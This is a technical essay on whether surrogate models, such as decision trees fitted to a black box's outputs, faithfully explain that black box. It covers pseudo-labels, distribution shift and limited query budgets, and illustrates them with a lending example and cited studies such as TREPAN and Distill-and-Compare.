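# Surrogate explanations of black-box models: do they stay faithful under pseudo-labels and distribution shift?

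## What a surrogate explains, and what it means for it to be faithful

A surrogate model is a simple, readable model trained to imitate a black box, which is a model that people can't read. The black box, f, takes an input x, such as a loan application, and returns an output f(x), such as "approve" or "refuse". The surrogate, g, takes the same application and predicts f(x). Both outputs are distinct from the true outcome, y, which is whether the applicant would repay. People who want to know why f refused an application read g instead, assuming that both models rely on the same features.

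Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if a company keeps it secret. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, give the usual reason for deploying such a model, which is that neural networks and random forests typically predict better than readable models, so it is often worth deploying the complex model and explaining it afterwards. Rudin denies that complex models predict better on tabular data with meaningful features, and she wants high-stakes users to replace the black box with a readable model. That advice is of little use to an outside auditor or a bank that bought its model from a vendor, since neither can replace the model.

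Some users also have a legal duty to explain. A US creditor that refuses a loan must send the applicant the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the rule requires these to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the statute and the official interpretation still stand, although the consumer-finance regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025. A reason taken from g satisfies such a rule only if it accurately describes a factor that f used.

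A surrogate can be a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. It can also be a rule list or a linear model, which are readable too if they are short. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 works on evaluating explanations, separates global surrogates, which reconstruct the black box's overall logic, from local ones, which cover the neighbourhood of a particular input. Some local surrogates yield an attribution, which scores how much each input feature contributed to an output. With a tree, the explanation of one decision is the path from the first test to the leaf. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) uses trees in this way and makes the explanations conditional on the tree matching the black box sufficiently.

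To fit a surrogate, the analyst picks a family of readable models and searches it for the member whose outputs differ least from f's, on average over some distribution of inputs p(x). In the notation of Lakkaraju and colleagues, with f for the black box and ℓ for a penalty on mismatches:

g = arg min E over p(x) of ℓ(g(x), f(x))

The outcome y appears nowhere in this formula. The distribution p(x) does, and the guarantee extends no further than p(x).

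### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

Accuracy is how often a model's output matches the true outcome. Fidelity is how often, or how closely, the surrogate's output matches the black box's output on a stated set of inputs. Both are calculated the same way, except that fidelity uses the black box's outputs as the correct answers. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) describes this as treating the black box as an oracle. A surrogate can have high fidelity but mediocre accuracy. In an insurance-cost example from Eshbaugh's *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear surrogate closely matched a neural network's outputs but predicted the real costs worse than a linear model fitted to them directly.

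An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the black box's output depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard account in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, where they call an interpretation faithful when it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They worry that a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing explanation could mistake the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

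An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the nicer-looking highlights would help them identify correct outputs, but the highlights would not reflect what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. It should not involve human-provided correct answers either, since an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

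Jacovi and Goldberg trace existing tests of faithfulness to a few unstated assumptions. One of these, which they call the model assumption, bears directly on surrogates. Under this assumption, two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Fidelity is its most direct application. If g's output differs from f's on an input, then g's reasoning differs too, and the explanation fails for that input.

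Two models that give different outputs must work differently, but matching outputs on a limited set of inputs are much weaker evidence that they work the same way. Lakkaraju and colleagues show this with an example in which two features, x1 and x2, are perfectly correlated in the data. The outcome is positive when x1 is at least zero. The black box f predicts positive when x2 is at least zero, and the surrogate g does so when x1 is at least zero. The surrogate then matches both f and the outcome on every input, even though it uses a feature that f ignores. Collecting more labels from the same data would not help, because a black box that uses x1 and one that uses x2 would label all of it identically. The mistake can be detected only when the features stop being perfectly correlated. If they become independent and each is at least zero half the time, agreement between g and f drops to 50%.

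Rudin's example is an analysis of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict rearrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and, because that model depended on race, accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a surrogate can put weight on race even if COMPAS does not use it. Rudin does not show that COMPAS ignores race, but her argument only requires that ProPublica's inference be invalid.

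Papers use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" inconsistently. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) defines fidelity as agreement with the mechanisms a model used, which is faithfulness in the sense above. For any explanation that can simulate the model, *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) defines faithfulness as approximation loss, which is fidelity. A reader who sees "a faithful surrogate" in a paper should therefore check what was measured, which is usually agreement between outputs. Dembinsky and colleagues list 34 works that propose a measure of output agreement for surrogates and three that propose a measure of what they call internal faithfulness.

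Perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach for any explanation simpler than the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an interpretation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, which means the two will always differ on some inputs. They ask researchers to grade how faithful a method is, by model and task or by region of the input space, rather than declare it faithful or unfaithful. For surrogates, grading by region seems more useful, because a tree can approximate f well for one kind of applicant and badly for another.

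An explanation can be graded only if it makes a definite claim, and a tree path can be read as making more than one. Someone who reads "refused: debt above half of income, under two years in the job" may take it to mean that these facts are enough for f to refuse, or that f would have decided otherwise if they had been different. Shanklin and colleagues, who do not analyze surrogate trees, find the same kind of ambiguity in attributions and in explanations that pick out a set of important features. They show that three established tests of faithfulness can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful, and they attribute this to faithfulness being a shared requirement that is not fully specified.

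### Three disagreement rates

Write d(a, b) for the share of inputs on which a and b differ. There are three such rates: d(g, f) is the surrogate's infidelity, d(f, y) is the black box's error and d(g, y) is the surrogate's error. If g matches f on an input and f matches y there, then g matches y. Every input on which g is wrong about the world is therefore one where g departs from f, or f is wrong, or both. Counting such inputs gives the triangle inequality:

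d(g, y) ≤ d(g, f) + d(f, y)

The same reasoning with the roles exchanged gives a lower limit on g's error rate, the difference between d(g, f) and d(f, y). If g disagrees with f on 10% of inputs and f is wrong on 15%, then g is wrong on between 5% and 25%. These limits hold only if all three rates are for the same inputs.

When there are only two possible outputs, the relation becomes exact. If f is wrong about an applicant and g disagrees with f, then g must be right. So d(g, y) equals d(g, f) + d(f, y) minus twice the share of inputs on which f is wrong and g disagrees with it. Those disagreements make g more accurate but less faithful to f, and an analyst who selects surrogates by accuracy will reward them.

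A surrogate can predict real outcomes accurately without being faithful to the black box. Suppose ten people apply for a loan. The black box approves those with at least two years in their current job, but the people who would repay are exactly those whose debts are below half their income. The two conditions agree on six of the ten applicants. A surrogate that used the debt condition would therefore predict repayment correctly for all ten but match the black box on only six.

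A surrogate that tests debt predicts repayment correctly for all ten applicants. It disagrees with f on four of them, but it is unfaithful for all ten because f does not use debt. A surrogate that tests time in the job is faithful because it matches f on all ten applicants and tests what f tests, though it is wrong about repayment for four of them. A lender deciding whom to fund should prefer the debt rule. An applicant who asks why f refused her needs the rule about time in the job, even though it makes mistakes about repayment.

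### Labels that come from a model

A pseudo-label is a label that a model, rather than a person or a recorded outcome, gives to an unlabelled input. Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision*, define it as a vector of class probabilities that a predictive model produces and that the learning problem did not supply. The vector may put all its weight on one class. The aim is normally to approximate y with little labelling effort, so Kage and colleagues judge pseudo-labels by how closely they resemble the ground truth. They also count knowledge distillation, in which one network's outputs serve as training labels for another, as a use of pseudo-labels. A surrogate learns from f in much the same way. A pseudo-label from any model other than the current black box, such as g or an older version of f, is a stand-in label.

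In self-training, a model learns from the labelled inputs, labels some unlabelled ones, and learns again from the enlarged set, for as many rounds as the analyst chooses. Some versions accept only the most confident predictions in each round. Self-training predates the term "pseudo-label" in deep learning, which Kage and colleagues trace to a 2013 paper by Lee. Its characteristic weakness is confirmation bias, in which wrong predictions become training data and grow more entrenched. If the model is a surrogate, all the labels it adds are stand-in labels.

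Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the rule that assigns labels to them, p(y | x), stays the same. The analyst builds the surrogate on source inputs, and people use its explanations on target inputs. For example, if a surrogate built on last year's applications is used to explain f on this year's, there is covariate shift if the mix of applicants has changed and f has not.

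Whether a pseudo-label is correct depends on what the learner is meant to predict. If f refuses an applicant who would have repaid, "refuse" is the wrong label for y but the exact label for fidelity, because g has to predict f(x). Nobody needs to clean such labels or check them against outcomes. This matters a good deal in lending, where nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Accuracy on refused applicants is therefore unknowable, but measuring fidelity on them takes only one query to f per applicant. Labels produced by f are exact for fidelity by definition, whereas stand-in labels may differ from f(x) on any input.

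The same definition simplifies the problem of distribution shift. Suppose a recession brings in more self-employed applicants and also makes applicants less likely to repay than earlier ones with identical forms. This changes both the inputs and the labelling rule for a model that predicts repayment, but only the inputs for g, because f still returns the same answer to the same form. As long as f is fixed, any change in the inputs is a pure covariate shift for g, whatever happens to y.

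A shift is purely a covariate shift only if the vendor does not retrain f and g receives everything that f reads. Retraining changes the labelling rule and turns all of f's earlier answers into pseudo-labels. If f also uses a bank history that g does not receive, two applicants with identical inputs to g can get different answers from f, and the proportion of such applicants who get each answer can drift. Even a pure covariate shift can make g less faithful, since g may imitate f poorly on inputs that were rare when the analyst fitted it.

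### A lender with few queries

Suppose a lender has bought f from a vendor, and f returns only "approve" or "refuse" for each application. The lender wants a surrogate it can read, so it chooses a decision tree of depth four, which asks at most four questions about an applicant and has at most 16 leaves. The lender has 20,000 unlabeled applications, 16,000 from salaried applicants and 4,000 from self-employed ones. The vendor allows 1,000 queries to f for training the tree and another 400 for auditing it.

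Someone with unlimited queries would find that the tree agrees with f on 95% of the salaried applicants and 70% of the self-employed. Overall fidelity is the average weighted by group size, 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. The tree disagrees with f on 800 salaried applicants and 1,200 self-employed ones, so the self-employed account for three fifths of the disagreements even though they are a fifth of the applicants.

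Rudin objects that a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, nobody can trust the explanations or the black box. At least 10% are wrong, because the tree may also reach the same decision as f using features f does not use. But her argument is strongest when nobody can tell where the errors are, and here they are concentrated among self-employed applicants. The tree's decision differs from f's for 30% of them, compared with 5% of salaried applicants. A lender that knew these two figures could show the tree's explanations to salaried applicants, provided it also checked that the tree's reasons match f's, and withhold them from self-employed applicants.

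The lender does not know them, but it can use its 400 audit queries to estimate them. If it spends both budgets on this pool, 18,600 applications will still lack an answer from f. The tree could label those without further queries, as could an older copy of f if the lender had kept one, but both would give stand-in labels.

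## Choosing who labels the unlabelled inputs

The lender can leave the 18,600 unlabelled applications out of training or label them. A surrogate learns to imitate the labels it is trained on, so the choice of labeller determines which model its explanation describes. The labels can come from f, from a mixture of f and recorded outcomes, from another model such as an older version of f, or from g itself.

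### Labels from the black box

*Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (2024) describes the standard procedure, in which the black-box model f labels every input. A surrogate trained on these labels explains f, although a small model may imitate a large one poorly even with exact labels.

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, show how much the explanation depends on the labels. They fitted two readable models to the same people and features: a mimic model trained on the black box's risk scores, and an outcome model trained on what actually happened. Both were additive models, which sum a separate curve for each feature (and sometimes for pairs of features), so a reader can compare them feature by feature.

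One of their black boxes was a Chicago Police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The data contain 16 features, and the police say the score uses eight of them. The mimic model gave weight to those eight and none to the others, which include race and sex. The outcome model also gave weight to the unused features, because they help to predict shootings. Anyone using the outcome model to explain the score would have concluded that the score depends on features the police say it doesn't use.

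In another test, Tan and colleagues knew the black box's formula, which added 3 points for one feature of a police stop and 1 point for each of two others. The mimic model recovered those numbers from 126,457 stops and gave zero points to the remaining features. This was an easy case because the formula was linear and the data contained every feature it used. COMPAS was harder to mimic. Adding about 3,000 people with COMPAS scores but no recorded outcomes to the training data reduced the mimic model's typical error on the ten-point scale only from 2.0 to 1.98. Tan and colleagues suspect that the data lack features COMPAS uses, a problem that more labels would not fix.

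### Recorded outcomes mixed with the black box's labels

If an analyst keeps recorded outcomes as training labels and uses f to label only the remaining inputs, the recorded outcomes will contradict f on any input that f gets wrong. Suppose 20% of the training labels are recorded outcomes and f is right on 85% of those inputs. Then 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of all training labels contradict f, or 600 labels in a training set of 20,000.

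The damage to g can be larger or smaller than 3%. If the 600 labels are scattered, f's labels will outvote them in nearly every leaf of a small tree and g will barely change. If they are concentrated, they can flip whole leaves. The triangle inequality gives a limit. Write z for the mixed labels and g* for the readable model that best matches f. If g fits z at least as well as g* does, then on the training inputs

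d(g, f) ≤ d(g, z) + d(z, f) ≤ d(g*, z) + d(z, f) ≤ d(g*, f) + 2 d(z, f)

With d(z, f) = 3%, mixing in the outcomes lowers fidelity by at most six percentage points. If the best tree would match f on 90% of the applications, the tree fitted to the mixed labels matches it on at least 84%. Ordinary tree-growing algorithms do not guarantee the best fit, so for them the six-point limit is only a guide. Six points is also a large loss if it falls on one group. It amounts to 1,200 applicants, which would be 30% of the lender's self-employed applicants if all 1,200 were self-employed.

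In lending, the contradictions also go in one direction, because only funded loans have outcomes. If f chose which loans to fund, a contradiction occurs when a borrower defaults and f's "approve" is replaced with "refuse". A surrogate trained on this mixture of labels will tend to look stricter than f.

The conflict shrinks if f was trained on the same outcomes. The 85% in the example is f's accuracy on new inputs, but a flexible model usually reproduces most of its training labels. If f matches 99% of them, contradictions fall to 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.2% of the training set, though f isn't necessarily more accurate on other inputs. The lender can't count on this reduction, since the vendor trained f on other people's loans.

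### Labels from an older version, another model or the surrogate

If an older version of f labels the inputs, g explains that older version. Suppose g matches the old version on 90% of applications and the old version matches the current one on 92%. By the triangle inequality, g then agrees with the current f on between 82% and 98% of applications. A lender that had kept an old copy could narrow this range without new queries by running the copy on the 1,000 training applications and comparing its answers with those it has already bought from f.

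Analysts can use old labels without knowing it. Tan and colleagues also studied ratings that Lending Club, an online lender, gave to loans between 2007 and 2011. The company says it refreshes its models periodically, so a surrogate fitted to all five years of ratings may describe a blend of models, none of which may still be in use.

A model other than f can be a bad labeller even if it is accurate. Two models that are each right on 85% of inputs can disagree on up to 30% of them, if their mistakes fall on different inputs. A large general-purpose model might label loan applications accurately, judged by repayment, and still predict f's decisions poorly.

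The surrogate can also label the remaining applications itself. Each label is g's current answer, so it contains no new information about f, and training on it reinforces g's existing predictions. In the lender's case, about 10% of these labels would differ from f's outputs overall, and about 30% would differ for self-employed applicants. Repeating the procedure can spread these errors, as described in a later section.

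### The self-labelling grey-box

Grau, Sengupta and colleagues (2020), in *An Interpretable Semi-Supervised Classifier Using Two Different Strategies for Amended Self-Labeling*, carried out a large experiment on readable models trained on a mixture of true labels and a black box's labels. Their method, the self-labelling grey-box, starts with a small labelled set and a larger unlabelled one. It has three steps:

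1. Fit a black box to the labelled set, with extra weight on the rarer classes.
2. Have the black box label every unlabelled input, in a single pass.
3. Fit a readable model to both sets together, keeping the true labels where they exist.

This is the milder form of the mixed case, because the black box was trained on the same true labels that the readable model keeps.

Grau and colleagues worried that the black box's mistakes would mislead the readable model, so they tried two ways of weighting the training inputs. One of them, confidence weighting, weights each pseudo-label by the probability the black box gave it. This requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that labels given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

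The other scheme comes from rough set theory, a way of handling inconsistent data. It treats two inputs as similar if they score at least 0.98 on a similarity measure. For each class, it finds the inputs whose similar inputs all carry that label (the positive region), those whose similar inputs carry mixed labels (the boundary) and those with no similar input in the class (the negative region). An input gains weight if its neighbourhood overlaps the positive region of its own class, gains half as much for overlapping the boundary, and loses weight for overlapping the negative region. Grau and colleagues also applied these weights to true labels, since those can be wrong too.

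The experiments used 55 tabular datasets, each with 100 to 19,000 inputs and 2 to 28 classes. Only 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the training inputs kept their labels. The black box was a random forest, a neural network or a support vector machine. The readable model was a decision tree (C4.5) or one of two kinds of rule list (PART and RIPPER).

They measured performance with Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect agreement, here with the true labels. They also measured growth, which is the number of rules in the readable model divided by the number that the same algorithm produces from the labelled inputs alone. These are the averages with a random forest as the black box:

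| Readable model | Weighting | Kappa, 10% labelled | Growth, 10% labelled | Kappa, 40% labelled | Growth, 40% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5 tree | none | 0.56 | 4.24 | 0.61 | 3.95 |
| C4.5 tree | confidence | 0.55 | 2.74 | 0.61 | 3.39 |
| C4.5 tree | rough sets | 0.56 | 2.26 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| PART rules | none | 0.56 | 3.07 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| PART rules | confidence | 0.56 | 2.11 | 0.62 | 1.30 |
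| PART rules | rough sets | 0.56 | 1.99 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| RIPPER rules | none | 0.55 | 3.93 | 0.62 | 2.67 |
| RIPPER rules | confidence | 0.54 | 2.96 | 0.60 | 2.54 |
| RIPPER rules | rough sets | 0.53 | 2.42 | 0.59 | 1.20 |

Grau and colleagues used PART with rough-set weights in their comparison with four established self-labelling methods. With 10% of the data labelled, its kappa was 0.56, against 0.48 to 0.51 for the other methods. With 40% labelled, its kappa was 0.62 against 0.56 to 0.60, and its lead over two of the four was no longer statistically significant.

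Weighting made the rule sets much smaller but not noticeably more accurate, and rough-set weighting made RIPPER worse. The choice of black box affected accuracy more. With 10% of the data labelled and no weighting, replacing the random forest with a neural network or a support vector machine lowered kappa from 0.55–0.56 to 0.49–0.51, about the same as the rival methods.

Grau and colleagues do not report how often the readable model agreed with the random forest. They could have measured this with kappa, but they used kappa only to compare predictions with true labels. Their evidence therefore concerns accuracy and simplicity. That suits their purpose, because the readable model makes the final predictions in their system, so its rules correctly describe how those predictions are made. The lender's case is different because f makes the decisions.

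### Correcting labels and preserving fidelity

Suppose f refuses all 600 self-employed applicants whose business is under a year old, and 400 of them would have repaid. If the lender somehow learned this and corrected the labels, the group would have 400 "approve" labels and 200 "refuse" labels. A tree with a leaf for the group would then approve all 600. It would be right about 400 applicants instead of 200, but its agreement with f in the group would fall from 600 to zero, so it couldn't explain to an applicant why f refused her.

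Deleting the 400 wrong labels does less damage, since the remaining 200 are all "refuse". But a tree with only 16 leaves is less likely to give a group of 200 its own leaf than a group of 600. If the tree puts these applicants in a leaf with more than 200 approvals, the refusals disappear from the explanation. An auditor would want to see them, because they are f's most important mistake in this example.

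Down-weighting by confidence leaves the labels unchanged but changes how much each input counts. When f supplies the labels, the weighted surrogate g minimises its mismatch with f as if inputs occurred in proportion to p(x) times f's confidence. With two possible outputs, the effect is fairly mild, because f is at least 50% confident in its answer and a borderline case therefore counts at least half as much as a certain one. Dropping every label below 90% confidence is harsher, because g is then not penalised for disagreeing with f on the dropped inputs.

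Grau and colleagues recognise that weighting can turn a global surrogate "towards a more local one", since it learns mostly from the confident cases and so mostly explains those. They think it makes sense to explain the most certain predictions, and that weighting may also reduce the number of rules. This is a fair defence for a surrogate that has to be short and readable. It is weaker when the explanations are for people affected by f, since an applicant whom f only just refused has at least as much use for the reason as one whom it refused with near certainty. A further problem is that rough-set weighting treats a label that conflicts with its neighbours as probably wrong, so if f really does treat a few applicants differently from others like them, their labels lose weight.

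Iliopoulos, Kontonis and colleagues (2022), in *Weighted Distillation with Unlabeled Examples*, give an exact formula for such weights. In their terms, a "teacher" network labels inputs for a smaller "student". They assume that the teacher gives a wrong label to input x with probability p_err(x) and the true label otherwise. Let D(x) be the student's loss against the wrong label divided by its loss against the true one. The weight is

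w(x) = 1 / (1 + p_err(x) × (D(x) − 1))

The teacher's mistakes multiply the student's loss at an input x by some factor on average, and weighting the loss by the inverse of that factor cancels their effect. If the teacher is wrong 20% of the time and a wrong label makes the loss six times as large, the average loss doubles, so the weight is one half. Iliopoulos and colleagues estimate the teacher's error rate and the increase in loss from a small set of inputs with true labels, averaging over those where the teacher and student were about as confident as they are at x. They also cap the weights at 1.

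Their target is the true label, and they say that forcing the student to match the teacher's inaccurate predictions is harmful. When the goal is fidelity, the target is f(x) instead. If f also supplies the labels, p_err(x) is zero everywhere and the formula gives every input a weight of 1, so their theory implies no weighting.

The formula could be more useful for stand-in labels. If an older version of f supplies them, p_err(x) becomes the chance that the old version's label for x differs from the current version's. The lender could estimate this by setting aside some of its 1,000 training queries. Using the formula this way would push the surrogate towards f rather than the truth. This follows from the mathematics, but Iliopoulos and colleagues did not test it, and it would depend on confidence predicting well where the two versions differ.

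More recent work mostly refines the weights while keeping the true label as the target. *Knowledge Distillation with Adapted Weight* (2025) reports that weights based on each example's influence beat uniform weights when 10% or 20% of the training data was deliberately mislabelled. *Mobility Helps Learning* (2026) applies a weight of the same form as Iliopoulos and colleagues' to pseudo-labels that pass a filter, and proves that this weighting recovers the loss against clean labels.

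*Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) addresses the choice between a recorded label and a pseudo-label for the same input. Its method scores the reliability of each, meaning its closeness to the clean label, and uses the pseudo-label only if the recorded label looks unreliable and the pseudo-label looks reliable. If the recorded label scores 0.2 and the pseudo-label 0.3, their weights are 0.2 and (1 − 0.2) × 0.3 = 0.24. The example's total weight is then 0.44, less than half that of a fully trusted one. If the aim were fidelity to the black box f, f's label would always score 1 and the recorded label would be irrelevant.

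*Adapt, Label, Distill* (2026) describes how deleting doubtful labels can backfire when training a model to detect objects in images. If the teacher model has low confidence in an object and the analyst removes its label, the student may learn to treat that region as background. The paper proposes keeping uncertain labels but giving them no weight in the loss. A tree has a similar problem, since it still makes predictions for applicants whose labels were deleted, based on the other applicants in their leaf.

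### Do accurate imitators agree with their teachers?

The evidence is mixed on whether a student that becomes more accurate also comes to resemble its teacher. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, trained small language models on the outputs of larger ones and tested them on 19 tasks. Distillation raised the smaller models' average performance by up to 10%, but on most of the mathematical and commonsense tasks they found no significant correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with its teacher. On one arithmetic benchmark the correlation was −0.63. They also found little relation between a student's performance and how closely its written reasoning matched its teacher's, though they measured this match by overlap in wording, which is a rough proxy for similarity in reasoning.

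*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found the opposite in experiments where training data were scarce and the teacher and student had the same design. Students that agreed more with their teachers improved more, although agreement never reached 100%.

These results are compatible. When the teacher is right on most inputs, learning to match it and learning to be right are largely the same task. The two tasks differ on the inputs the teacher gets wrong, and these matter more the more a student improves on its teacher. *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) proves a related result about the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. Under certain assumptions, if the teacher's gap is large, a student can have a much smaller one only by diverging further from the teacher. None of these experiments used readable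 surrogates, so they support the general point but don't show how large the conflict would be for a small tree.

A lender with repayment records can use them without adding them to the surrogate's training labels. Like Tan and colleagues, it can fit a second readable model to the outcomes and compare it with the surrogate. They chose additive models partly because they saw no obvious way to compare two decision trees. On COMPAS, the comparison showed that the surrogate gave women a higher risk than their outcomes warranted and men a lower one. A single model trained on a mixture of scores and outcomes would have obscured that difference.

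## Fitting a readable model to the black box's outputs

Even when f supplies every label, a surrogate usually disagrees with it on some inputs. The permitted family of readable models may contain nothing that matches f, the analyst may have too few labels to find the best member, or the fitting algorithm may miss it. To separate these losses, let g* be the tree of the permitted size that best matches f over p(x), gₙ the one that best matches f on the n inputs the analyst has queried, and g the tree the algorithm actually returns. Then

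d(g, f) = d(g*, f) + [d(gₙ, f) − d(g*, f)] + [d(g, f) − d(gₙ, f)]

The terms on the right are the losses from simplicity, from too few queries and from poor fitting.

Suppose the best depth-four tree would match f on 94% of the lender's applications, the depth-four tree that best fits its 1,000 training queries would match on 92%, and the tree its software returns would match on 90%. Limiting the tree to depth four then lowers agreement by six percentage points, and scarce queries and poor fitting lower it by two each. The lender can measure training fidelity (agreement with f on the inputs used for fitting) and held-out fidelity (agreement on inputs kept out of the fitting), but it can't observe these three losses separately.

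| Source of the loss | Training fidelity | Held-out fidelity | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree too simple | Low | About as low | A larger tree |
| Too few queries | High | Clearly lower | More queries |
| Poor fitting | Lower than another tree of the same size achieves | Usually low too | Another algorithm or starting point |

Training and held-out fidelity don't show whether a tree is too simple or poorly fitted. The only direct proof of poor fitting is another tree of the same size with higher training fidelity. If the algorithm finds the best fit, the fidelity of g* lies, on average, between the training and held-out values, because gₙ matches the training labels at least as well as g* does, and g* matches new inputs at least as well as gₙ does. With a poor fit, this no longer holds. In this example, a lender that took the 92% training fidelity as the ceiling for depth-four trees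 would be wrong.

### The procedure

1. Choose the inputs, and set some aside for testing before fitting anything.
2. Query f on each training input.
3. Record either f's hard label ("approve") or, if f reveals it, the score behind the label.
4. Fit a readable model of limited size to the recorded outputs.
5. Prune the parts that don't improve agreement with f.
6. Query f on the set-aside inputs and measure agreement there.

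One query per input is enough if f always gives the same answer to the same input. If its answers contain random noise, averaging k answers to one input divides the variance of the noise by k. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (Cui and Pei, 2026) makes this point. In a linear model, though, querying k times as many different inputs reduces the variance of the fitted weights about as much as querying each input k times, so repeated queries have no advantage while new inputs are available.

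Scores carry more information than hard labels. An applicant who scores 0.51 and one who scores 0.99 both get "approve", but only the scores show which of them was nearly refused. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, replacing a teacher's scores with hard labels consistently reduced the students' accuracy gains, most of all when training data were scarce. Those students were neural networks, so this only suggests what would happen with trees. Scores can also be a disadvantage for a small tree, which may use up splits separating 0.7 from 0.95 when both mean "approve". The lender has to use hard labels because its vendor returns only decisions.

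Pruning usually protects a tree against mislabelled examples. When the labels are f's exact outputs, pruning mainly removes splits that the algorithm chose on too little evidence. It also removes splits with "refuse" on both sides, which add a condition to an applicant's explanation without changing any prediction. The final test needs inputs that were not used to guide the pruning (a later section covers how many).

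### Extra queries where the tree runs short

Every split in a tree divides the labels between two branches, so the lowest splits are based on the fewest labels. The lender's 1,000 training queries include about 200 self-employed applicants. If the tree separates them at the root, each of the last splits in their branch is based on about 50 labels.

Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, query the black box, a neural network, while growing a decision tree to approximate it. Their algorithm, TREPAN, starts with the network's predictions on the data it was trained on and estimates how the values of each feature are distributed. Before splitting a node, it generates inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to that node, drawing each feature separately from its distribution. It queries the network on these inputs until it has at least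 1,000 examples for the split.

TREPAN next expands the leaf with the most fidelity to gain. It scores each leaf by multiplying the share of inputs that reach it by the share of those inputs on which the tree disagrees with the network. If the lender's tree had one leaf for each group, with agreement rates of 95% and 70%, the salaried leaf would score 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and the self-employed leaf 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06. TREPAN would therefore expand the self-employed leaf first, even though it receives only a quarter as many inputs.

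A node stays a leaf once further queries make it very likely that nearly all inputs there get the same answer. Splits can be "m-of-n" tests, such as "at least two of these three conditions hold". Craven and Shavlik capped their trees at 15 tests, which is as many as a full tree of depth four contains. These are their results on held-out data:

| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Tree fidelity | Average number of tests |
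|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

On protein-coding DNA, a conventional tree (C4.5) learned directly from the data used 155 tests and was slightly less accurate than TREPAN's tree. On the promoter task, TREPAN's tree was right more often than it agreed with the network. Because this task has two classes, the three disagreement rates imply that the tree was right and the network wrong on about 6% of the test examples.

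Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, generate inputs from a mixture of Gaussians, a set of bell-shaped clusters fitted to the training data. An older method, born-again trees, draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that don't reach the node, which leaves few examples deep in the tree. Bastani and colleagues instead draw directly from the part of the mixture that satisfies the node's conditions. They then choose the split that most reduces Gini impurity, which for a node is

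(share of all inputs reaching the node) × (1 − Σ p_y²)

where p_y is the share of the node's inputs to which f gives output y. Impurity is zero when f gives all of them the same answer.

As the number of samples per split grows, the extracted tree provably converges to the tree that the same split-by-split procedure would build from unlimited data, assuming no two splits tie for best. This theorem covers only the error from too few queries. Even with unlimited data, the tree can be too simple to match the black box, and the procedure can miss a better tree of the same size.

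In 12 comparisons, their trees had higher fidelity than those of CART, a standard tree learner. Most of the classification results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for a perfect match with f. On breast-cancer data with a random forest as f, their tree scored 0.957 and CART's scored 0.945. The largest gain among the classification tasks, from 0.818 to 0.900, was on the smallest dataset, which has 97 patients and is where extra queries should help most. With a neural network as f, the gain on the same data was only 0.022.

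#### Made-up inputs and query budgets

Made-up inputs can be unrealistic. Drawing each feature separately, as TREPAN does, could produce a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job. The label for that applicant is exact, since f gave it, but a tree with 16 leaves may use one of them on such impossible applicants. But drawing features separately would also break the perfect correlation in the earlier example and show which of the two features f used.

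These methods also need many more examples than the lender has. If a full depth-four tree needs 1,000 examples at each of its 15 splits, the lender's 1,000 labelled applications are enough for the root. They also provide 1,000 examples at each of the three levels below, but those levels need 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000. TREPAN would have to make 11,000 more queries to supply the rest, in addition to those it uses to decide where to stop.

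The lender could do the same on a smaller scale, choosing real applications from its pool instead of inventing them. Suppose it queries the black box on 600 random applications and saves 400 queries for the last splits among the self-employed. Each of those splits would use about 130 labels instead of 50, while each of the last splits among salaried applicants would use 120 instead of 200. As long as the lender picks at random among the applications that reach a node, the extra labels don't bias the choice of split there. The lender must still estimate overall fidelity on a random sample of the pool, because its training set overrepresents self-employed applicants.

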